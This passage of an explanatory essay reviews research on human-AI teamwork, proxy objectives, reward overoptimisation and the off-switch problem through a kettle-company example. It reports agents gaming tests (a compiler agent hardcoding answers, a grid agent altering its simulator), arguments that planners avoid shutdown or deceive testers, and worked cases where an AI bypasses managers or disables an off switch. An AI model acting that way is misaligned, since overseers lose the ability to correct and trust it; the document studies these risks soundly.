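At its strongest setting, the engine would have won 94% of the points if it had played the games itself, but it was only a moderately good manager. It probably chose moves that it could have followed up well, but Maia and Leela had to play the rest of the game. A brilliant consultant could make the same mistake by giving the kettle company a plan that only the consultant could carry out. The trained manager started without any chess knowledge and never saw the suggested moves, but it learned which partner to rely on in which positions.

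Teamwork helped less as Leela got stronger. In the more unequal teams, neither the engine nor the trained manager did better than Leela alone. The manager that could simulate the game still did better, choosing Leela's moves most of the time and Maia's at a few important points. Even a much weaker partner can sometimes be right when the stronger one is wrong, but the team benefits only if someone can tell when that happens.

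### A hundred experiments on people and AI

The average result outside chess is also discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments, in studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would do better than only about 41% of attempts by its better member.

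The marketing site Martech Zone quotes this figure but misreads it as showing that teams do worse than "either working alone". People could do much better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI would alone.

MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, reports that combinations of people and AI are most likely to succeed when people are better at the task than the AI, or when the task is to create something. The first condition fits the history of chess, where teams of people and engines lost their advantage as engines became much stronger than human players. The AI systems in these experiments are all more than three years old. Better AI gives people better advice but leaves them less to add, so the average result may not apply to current systems.

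The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. When the AI explained its advice, teams tended to do better than either member alone if people got this feedback, and worse than the better member if they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so feedback may not have caused the difference. But people may need to see an adviser's mistakes before they can recognise a bad explanation, which would explain the result. The kettle managers would get feedback every month from the plan to sell at a loss, but hardly any from the five-year plan.

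### Ranking 30 ventures before the results were known

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and recent AI models to predict which new products would attract the most money. The products were 30 American technology projects still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for products in advance. The people and models made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before the fundraising ended, so no model could have seen the results in training. They worked from summaries of about 500 words that left out the project's name and the amount raised so far.

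Twenty AI models compared every project with every other one in both orders, which is 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons per model. The more comparisons a project won, the higher it ranked. The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, had each make three comparisons, and pooled their answers into one ranking. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as venture capital, ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera so that they couldn't use AI.

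Csaszar and colleagues scored each ranking by its Spearman correlation with the actual results,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. They also worked out how much money each judge's top five projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

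| | Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' pooled ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 19% |

A correlation of 0.74 corresponds to a typical error of about six places out of 30, compared with nine for the best investor and 12 for a random ranking. The managers did surprisingly well on the last measure because they were good at spotting the few projects that raised a lot, though poor at ranking the mediocre ones. Those few projects matter most to someone deciding where to invest, since the amounts raised ranged from $10 to $481,926.

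Gemini's lead over the managers in correlation is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three recent students can't represent the best professional investors. Gemini was also the best of 20 models, some of which did much worse. However, the models also did well on a different set of 26 projects, where Gemini scored 0.63 and GPT-5 in its "high" setting scored 0.69.

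Mixing human and AI judgments did not improve on the best model. When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the result scored 0.67, lower than Gemini alone. Combining all the models, all the people, or both groups also did worse than Gemini alone. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together scored 0.77, but the improvement over Gemini alone was not statistically significant.

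The result looks much better from the investor's point of view. Mixing in Gemini's ranking raised the investor's score from 0.45 to 0.67 and closed about three-quarters of the gap. An investor who used Gemini's ranking alone would have closed all of it.

The mixture also doesn't show what an investor with an AI adviser would do, because the researchers combined the rankings only after both sides had finished. Nobody could question Gemini's reasoning or change their mind after reading it. Csaszar and colleagues describe two other studies from 2026 in which people used AI while they worked. In one, a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision, but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate. In the other, the design of the AI tool determined whether people examined its advice critically or just accepted it.

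### When a second opinion adds noise

A simple calculation shows why adding a weaker judgment can make a forecast worse. Suppose an AI system's sales forecasts have a typical error of 1,000 kettles and a manager's have a typical error of 3,000. If the errors are independent, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of

√(1,000² + 3,000²) / 2 ≈ 1,600 kettles

which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the manager's forecast a weight of only 10% would reduce the error to about 950, slightly better than the AI alone. A plain average helps only if the manager's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the AI's.

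Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help much either, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Csaszar and colleagues calculate that if the errors in ten runs have a correlation of 0.9, the runs contain about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasts.

People can gain more by overruling the AI selectively. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order and the best investor 67%. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 40% of pairs, and Gemini would be right on about 65% of those, so always overruling it would be worse than never overruling it. But an investor who overruled Gemini only when it was wrong would be right about 93% of the time, because both would be wrong on only 0.21 × 0.33, or 7%, of pairs. They probably make some of the same mistakes, so the possible gain is smaller. To gain anything, the investor has to be right more than half the time when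 they overrule Gemini.

People are most likely to manage this when they know something the AI doesn't. In the Kickstarter study, everyone had the same summaries, but a manager might know that the supermarket's buyer resigned yesterday. The manager should then distrust a forecast that depends on the buyer honouring an informal promise, and could tell the AI about the resignation and ask for a new forecast. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that in settings like theirs, people may contribute most by choosing the right questions, gathering information and acting on the forecasts.

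Even good checking takes time, which gives an advantage to a planner that doesn't need approval. If the kettle managers take a day to approve each price change and an AI-run rival changes its prices every hour, the rival can make 24 changes for each of theirs. To keep up, the managers could review results monthly and let their own AI change prices by up to 10% without approval. Between reviews, the AI would then decide prices within that limit, based on the objective they had given it.

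## When does a stronger planner serve people, and when does it harm them?

If the kettle managers let an AI system set prices between their monthly reviews, a stronger planner will get them more of whatever they told it to pursue. Whether the company benefits depends on what that objective leaves out, how hard the system pursues it, and how far ahead it looks when comparing results.

### An objective that leaves something out

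In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when a proxy objective becomes harmful. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives an AI system a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the system keeps raising its score on that proxy for as long as it can.

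Their example is a company that recommends online content. It cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but it tells its recommendation system to increase only the first two, which are easier to measure. The total value of all four rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the company chooses.

The pattern also appears with only two attributes. Suppose the kettle company's owners value both sales and customer goodwill, but tell an AI system to maximise sales. The budget is fixed, so money for advertising and discounts comes out of customer service, and each extra thousand sales costs more than the last. If x is sales in thousands, goodwill is 10 − x²/10 points. The owners value one point of goodwill as much as a thousand sales, so they want to maximise the total:

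| Sales (thousands) | Goodwill | Total value to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |

Going from 2,000 to 5,000 sales is worthwhile for the company, which gains 3 points of sales and loses 2.1 points of goodwill. With the next 3,000 sales, it loses another 3.9 points of goodwill. Goodwill doesn't count towards the system's score, so this loss gives the system no reason to stop at 5,000. A weak planner that could find ways to sell only 5,000 kettles would therefore serve the owners better than a strong one that could find ways to sell 20,000.

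Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could reduce that attribute further and raise its score. The result can be tolerable if the objective omits only something minor, such as the colour of the packaging.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss grows without limit. The first is that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when, as an attribute increases, each extra unit adds less value or requires giving up more of the other attributes. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, the system eventually does harm, whichever incomplete proxy people give it. If the first condition fails, a system can pursue at least one proxy forever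 while the results keep returning to an acceptable level.

The theorem describes the eventual outcome, not how soon the harm starts. In practice, losses also tend to have a floor. The kettle company would go bankrupt long before its goodwill reached minus a million. But bankruptcy may still hurt the owners badly, and a planner that affected a whole society could do much more damage before losses reached a floor.

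### Limiting side effects and updating the objective

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to stop the system from changing anything its objective omits. The proxy then tracks true value exactly, provided it weights the included attributes correctly. In the kettle example, goodwill would stay at 9.6, but sales would also stay at 2,000 because the company has no spare resources. A company with an idle factory could still gain. The harder problem is that the system would have to preserve many things that nobody has listed.

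The other remedy is for people to keep updating the objective. At each review, they find the attributes with the highest sensitivity and put those in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define sensitivity as the extra value from a small increase in an attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the kettle example, the sensitivity of sales is 5/x and that of goodwill is always 1. At 2,000 sales, the sensitivity of sales is 2.5, so the owners should ask for more sales. At 5,000, the two sensitivities are equal, and the owners should stop asking for more.

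This method guarantees an improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources. A wasteful system might destroy a lot of goodwill to sell one more kettle, and the only sure protection against that is to switch it off immediately. People also have to review the system often enough to keep up with the changes it makes. If sales rose by 1,000 between reviews, the owners could stop at 5,000, but if they rose by 15,000, sales would jump from 2,000 to 17,000, where the total value is −1.9. A faster planner therefore needs more frequent reviews or tighter limits on what it can do between them.

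Combining the two remedies gives the best result in the model. People let the system trade off only the most and least sensitive attributes while holding everything else constant, and they update that pair at each review. The outcome then converges on the best possible state. All of this assumes that people know what they value when they see it, and that the system doesn't interfere when they change its objective or turn it off.

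### How much optimisation a proxy can take

Developers face a version of this problem when they train language models. They often use a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality as a language model optimises that score harder.

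Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, optimised answers against the proxies, and then checked the answers with the gold model. They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher with the proxy.

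In both cases the true reward R rose and then fell, and these curves fitted it well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. The constant α reflects how quickly true reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both constants depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data.

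The best-of-n curve can be written as αd − βd², which has a slope of α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at

d = α / (2β)

where the true reward is at its peak of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, d = α/β, the whole gain has gone, and any further optimisation leaves the answers worse than they were at the start. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the number of answers determines d. These figures use invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

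| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Someone who saw only the proxy score would think that 60,000 answers gave the best result, because the proxy score keeps rising.

Random error in the proxy would not necessarily cause this fall in true reward. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with the same spread, about half of any increase in the proxy would be real. More optimisation would still help people, though less than the proxy suggested. Since true reward did fall, either the errors followed a less favourable pattern or the highest-scoring answers exploited mistakes in the proxy.

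A larger language model did not make the problem worse. When Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. In this experiment, the amount of optimization against the proxy mattered more than the model's capability. Larger proxy models and more preference data both reduced the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits results from newer methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fits those results about equally well.

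Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models and studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the safe divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the best achievable reward grows with the square root of that logarithm. Ignoring constants, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a million (1,000²) to double the safe divergence and a trillion (1,000⁴) to double the best achievable reward.

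In tests using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the prediction about reward explained about 95–99% of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several tests, so the exact formula is uncertain. Under either formula, collecting more data is a slow way to make stronger optimisation safe. The gold model was only a stand-in for people, whose preferences may be harder to learn.

### Why competence can be more dangerous than incompetence

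Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to agents that act in the world and are rewarded for outcomes. They imagine an agent that maintains a power grid's software and must reduce outages while passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety systems cut the power when a sensor reading is too high. The agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent that acted at random would be very unlikely to do this, because it would struggle even to get a software change accepted.

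People could correct this objective once they had noticed the problem. Marklund and colleagues argue that they could not rule out every such problem in advance. They prove that, under their assumptions, a designer who wants a safe result from a fully capable agent must supply at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between an acceptable result and what the agent would deliver if it pursued a random objective.

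If an acceptable result scores 0.5 and a random objective would yield about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be impossibly large, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But nobody has measured these quantities. The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues argue that allowing for similar outcomes would change little, but that argument is the weakest part of their case, since people and reward models both generalise from examples.

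Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Even with a poor objective, an agent can do better than uninformed behaviour if something limits its optimisation by the right amount. The result proves that a suitable objective and level of optimisation exist, but not that a designer could find them.

### Do more capable agents exploit faulty objectives more?

In an early experiment, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty objectives in four simulations: road traffic, a response to COVID-19, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those, performance dropped suddenly as capability passed some threshold.

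In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. Its designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road so that they didn't slow other traffic. For example, if merging would slow ten cars to 50 km/h, stopping one on the slip road while the other nine travel at 60 raises the average to 54, but the stopped car never finishes its journey.

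These sudden changes are hard to predict from tests of slightly weaker agents. But greater capability didn't always do harm. In one version of Riverraid, the designers gave a plane a proxy reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and shot less. They also scored more points in the ordinary game, which was the true objective, because surviving longer took them past more checkpoints.

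More recent evidence from coding agents points partly the other way. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a short data-reading program to an entire operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between an agent's scores on the two sets as a measure of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what people wanted.

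Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, but no model closed it completely. The gap also grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of results, it increased by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably reduce the gap and sometimes widened it.

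Some of this is probably incompetence. A weak model may try to make two features work together and fail, and it will get the same score as a model that didn't try. In one much clearer case, an agent that had to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form that a computer can run, instead produced 2,900 lines of code that recognised the test inputs and returned stored answers.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models directly for shortcuts of this kind, such as reading a hidden answer file or tampering with a test. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying design as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning. The two DeepSeek models also differ in other parts of their training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.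 Each model was tested on only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model that scored 0% could still have a true rate of a few per cent.

Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A system may behave well because a task is easy to do honestly, and people usually want a stronger planner for tasks that aren't. But simple precautions, such as removing the agents' access to the answer file, cut exploits by about 88% without reducing the agents' success at the tasks.

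These results don't support a general rule that more capable systems do more harm. A more capable agent may better understand what people want and be better able to deliver it, but it can also find exploits that a weaker one would miss. Which effect matters more depends on how easy the objective is to exploit and how hard the intended solution is.

### Why patient planners keep their options open

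An agent's planning horizon can also affect how it treats the people around it. Theorists usually describe this horizon with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value if γ is 0.5, and about 90% if γ is 0.99.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies what planners would do if given random objectives. It defines power as the ability to achieve goals in general, and measures it by how well a perfect planner could do from a given position, averaged over those objectives. A position with more options usually has more power. For example, if each option has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best of two options averages 2/3, while the best of three averages 3/4.

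Options are worth less if the planner has to wait for them. In one of their examples, one position lets a planner choose immediately between two permanent outcomes, while another offers three after an extra step. The position with three outcomes is better on average only if the discount factor γ is above 2/3.

They prove that when γ is close enough to 1, optimal planners tend to move towards positions from which they can reach more long-run outcomes. For example, if one path leads to a choice of three permanent outcomes and another leads only to shutdown, random rewards make each of the four outcomes equally likely to be the best. A very patient planner would then avoid shutdown under three objectives out of four. If the first path led to 999 outcomes, the planner would avoid shutdown under 999 objectives out of 1,000. This requires no survival instinct, because shutdown is the best outcome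 for very few objectives.

The tendency has exceptions, especially for impatient planners. Turner and colleagues describe a case with a discount factor (γ) of 0.12 and a particular distribution of rewards, in which about 91% of optimal planners choose the path with fewer options because it offers a better chance of an early reward.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that results like this provide little support for the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. His most important objection is that the theorem is about something much milder. An agent can find power useful without being willing to seek it at any cost to others. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also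 cares about other people and the law.

He also objects that random objectives are weak evidence about the objectives developers will choose. Developers test their systems and try to make them useful, so people need evidence about what those efforts will produce. Some of the dangers in the models might also have simple technical fixes.

He also objects to how the models represent the agents. The agents are meant to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but the models describe them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which most researchers consider inadequate even for describing human thought. The models also leave out moral understanding and motivation. AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments, so anyone who expects a superintelligent system to disregard those judgments needs to explain why.

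Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't prove there will be a catastrophe. His point about moral understanding is less reassuring, because an agent can know that people object to a plan and still have an objective that ignores their objections. The traffic agent's reward would have been the same if it had understood perfectly that drivers want to get home. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue AI systems will lack moral motivation, but says the argument still has to be made.

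Designers could also create such a motive by accident. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy can go badly wrong if it gives even a small reward for something that is useful only as a means. Suppose the kettle company's AI gets 5 points for each month of promising negotiations and 100 points for signing a supermarket contract, but can earn nothing for 50 months after signing. Signing averages about 2 points a month, so the AI earns more by negotiating for ever. An agent rewarded for building up cash or influence might similarly keep accumulating them instead of using them for what people wanted.

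A planner that gives the distant future a lot of weight will often have a reason to keep its options open and avoid shutdown, unless its designers give it a reason not to. Keeping options open is often harmless, as when the kettle company avoids a ten-year lease. It becomes dangerous if people's ability to stop or correct the planner limits its options.

### Can anyone test a long-term planner safely?

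In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) draw a much stronger conclusion about long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. They argue that if people might otherwise interfere with its goal, such an agent has an incentive to deceive them and escape their control.

Testing might not reveal this. If the testers give a very capable agent a real opportunity to escape control, the test is dangerous. If they give it only a fake opportunity, the agent may realise this and behave well until it gets a real one. The kettle managers would have the same difficulty with a dishonest employee who knew which invoices the auditors would check. They would expect a good test record from an honest agent, but also from a dishonest one that planned far enough ahead.

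Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They don't object in the same way to systems with short planning horizons, which gain little by behaving well now in order to misbehave much later.

The argument is strong for an agent that already recognises tests well and has a goal worth hiding, but it is weaker as an objection to testing in general. Thaman's tests did catch models taking shortcuts, and in 72% of those cases the model's written reasoning openly justified the shortcut. Testers can learn from such agents while the agents are still unable or unmotivated to hide their behaviour. It is hard to know when agents have become both able and motivated to hide it, and the sudden changes in behaviour that Pan and colleagues reported are a reason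 not to assume that the transition would be gradual.

*Position* (2025) also takes seriously the risk that advanced planning agents could cause extinction, but argues that governments should regulate agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Regulators may find these sequences easier to observe than how far ahead an agent plans. For example, they could require a person's approval after every ten actions, whatever the agent's goal.

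The two rules would catch different systems, however. An AI that changed kettle prices a thousand times without approval, to maximise only the next week's sales, would have a long sequence of actions but a short planning horizon. An adviser that recommended a single ten-year lease would take one action but plan years ahead. A planner with a long horizon could also evade a limit on autonomous actions by spreading a harmful plan over many steps that each looked innocent. The limit might still be a sensible precaution where regulators can't determine an agent's real planning horizon.

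### When better planning benefits people

A complete and correct objective would remove most of these problems, but nobody knows how to write one for a complicated task. Without it, better planning is most likely to benefit people when:

- the objective covers the things that could go badly wrong, or the planner leaves whatever it omits roughly as it was;
- people limit how hard the planner pursues the objective, and check the results with measures that it can't see or change;
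- the planner changes the world slowly enough for people to notice harm and update the objective in time;
- the planner counts only fairly near results, or has too few permissions to gain much from avoiding human control;
- people can still correct the planner or switch it off, and it has no reason to stop them.

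## When should a stronger planner defer to human judgment?

The kettle company's managers can stop an AI system whose plan looks wrong, but they will sometimes stop a good plan. The better the AI plans, the more it could gain by ignoring the managers when they are wrong, but it might also ignore them when they are right. Researchers have built several formal models of how a machine should weigh its own judgment against that of fallible people.

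### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical machine that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The machine is considering one action. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or defer by telling the person what it intends to do and letting them either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the AI wants to move kettle production to a cheaper factory. The move is worth +10 to the managers with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the AI defers to a manager who makes the wrong decision with probability e, the expected value is

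0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4, so a manager who is right only 65% of the time is still worth asking.

If the AI becomes 95% confident that the move is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the threshold falls to 0.05. In this example, an AI that favours acting should defer only if the manager is less likely than the AI to be wrong.

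The AI can calculate this correctly and still make a bad choice if its confidence is mistaken. Suppose the manager is wrong 10% of the time:

| | AI's estimate (95% of such moves are good) | True value if 60% are good | True value if 30% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 9 | 2 | −4 |
| Defer | 8.5 | 5 | 2 |

The AI acts in every case because it compares 9 with 8.5. If only 60% of such moves are good, the managers lose 3 points per decision because of its overconfidence. They may not get a chance to correct it, since its estimates give it no reason to ask.

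Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always makes the right choice is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether an action is good or bad. The machine benefits because it learns about the action from the person's choice. It would gain nothing by deferring to someone who pressed the switch at random, and it might do harm by deferring to someone who understood very little. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

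People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To represent this, the model has the person allow an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 5, a manager would be wrong about 12% of the time when the stakes were ±10, but 45% of the time when they were ±1. An AI that was 60% confident should then ask about the large decision and make the small one itself.

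In the model, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it defer too often, so designers can't solve the problem by making the machine doubt everything. The loss in value was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from, so extra doubt would especially hurt a planner whose main advantage is that it can consider many options.

### When the reason to defer disappears

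The result depends on the machine having the right amount of uncertainty about what people want and a reasonably accurate estimate of how reliable they are. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error in the machine's set of possible objectives can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. For example, if the programmers left out the possibility that managers care about customer goodwill, the machine could treat an order to stop a profitable but unpopular campaign as a mistake. Carey argues that a machine should obey shutdown commands even if most of its model of human values is wrong, perhaps by relying on one small module that engineers have verified.

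Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that the person is the machine's only source of information about the objective. Suppose the AI could instead study the managers' old emails and work out whether they would want the factory move, with a 2% chance of error. Deciding for itself this way would have an expected value of 6 − 10 × 0.02 = 5.8, compared with 5 for asking a manager who is wrong 10% of the time. The AI would have a reason to disable the switch, read the emails and then decide.

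Even a perfectly rational person may not be worth asking every time if the machine knows things that the person doesn't, as *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows. Suppose the AI knows whether a supplier is reliable, the managers know whether the warehouse is full, and neither can tell the other. The four combinations are equally likely, and an order of parts has these values:

| | Warehouse nearly empty | Warehouse full |
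|---|---|---|
| Reliable supplier | +4 | +4 |
| Unreliable supplier | +2 | −6 |

If the AI always asks, the managers should approve the order only when the warehouse is nearly empty, and the average result is 1.5. The AI can do better by ordering from reliable suppliers without asking. The managers then know that any supplier the AI asks about is unreliable, and the average rises to 2.5. The AI bypasses the managers half the time even though they never make a mistake. In this example, it would not need to bypass them if it could tell them what it knew about the supplier.

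Later work has also changed the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this version is artificial because the machine never learns the person's preferences. In the 2025 model, the machine learns them from the person's behaviour, and the person may reason imperfectly or be unable to compare some options.

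Some researchers have looked for designs that don't need the machine to be uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent with incomplete preferences. Such an agent might prefer earning £5,000 in a year to earning £4,000 in a year, but have no preference between running for a year and running for a month. It would then have no reason to make any effort to stay switched on.

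*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that it also matters whether someone has asked the agent to shut down. The request is credible evidence of what that person wants, so an agent that cares about human preferences will probably care whether it evades the request. This is a good reply to theorems that consider only what an agent prefers before anyone makes a request, but it doesn't help with an agent that cares little about human preferences.

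### When a robot should disobey an order

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but an AI system working for the kettle company would receive many instructions and could learn from them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether such a system should do what people order or what it thinks they want.

In their model, a person orders a robot (meaning any autonomous system) to take a particular action in each round, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action has several features, such as the sales and goodwill it would bring, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The person knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from the orders. The person is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes.

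Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as the average value of what it does minus the average value of what a person ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can improve on its orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

Suppose the managers repeatedly choose between two prices, and the better one is always worth £1,000 more. Because they are in a hurry, they order the worse price 20% of the time. An AI that had learned exactly what they valued would always pick the better price, so its average advantage over obeying them would be 0.2 × £1,000 = £200 per decision. If the AI doesn't know that they value goodwill, and so picks the worse price 30% of the time, its advantage is (0.2 − 0.3) × £1,000 = −£100 per decision, and the managers would be better off if it obeyed.

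Milli and colleagues prove that with a correct model, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the person ever makes mistakes. In their simulations, which had ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best one available. When the person made more mistakes, the robot learned more slowly but eventually had more to gain from disobeying.

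The robot did much worse when its model left out features that the person cared about. It disobeyed too often and could end up with a negative advantage. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it still eventually gained the full advantage. Designers who aren't sure whether people care about a feature should therefore include it.

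How a robot infers the weights also affects how obedient it is at the start. One simple method, maximum likelihood, picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. With a reasonable limit on the size of the weights, a robot using this method obeys its first order whenever some set of weights could justify that order. Its actions also stay the same if it misjudges how often the person makes random mistakes. The theoretically best robot has neither property, so the simpler method may be safer for a robot with an imperfect model.

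### A check for missing values

Milli and colleagues use this initial obedience to test whether the robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it infers weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action using those weights. If the model is complete, nearly every order will pass this test. If too many fail, the robot keeps obeying instead of acting on its own estimate.

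Suppose the AI thinks the managers care only about a factory's cost and speed. One factory is good on both, one is average and one is poor, with equal steps between them. The managers choose the average factory. No weights on cost and speed could make it the best choice, even if the managers preferred slow, expensive factories. They must have made a mistake or care about something else, such as safety testing. If this happens often, it becomes more likely that they care about something else.

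In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with this check than without it, and robots with complete models did equally well in the long run either way. But the check might not catch an omission that hadn't yet affected the managers' orders. If the safest factory had always been the cheapest too, the AI could pass the trial period even if its model of their preferences left out safety, and then choose a dangerous factory as soon as one was cheaper.

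The model also assumes that people's mistakes are random, but people can err consistently in one direction, as most of the thesis students did. A robot that learned from people who consistently set deadlines too early might conclude that they liked missing them. Milli and colleagues accept that real people differ from the person in their model, and suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

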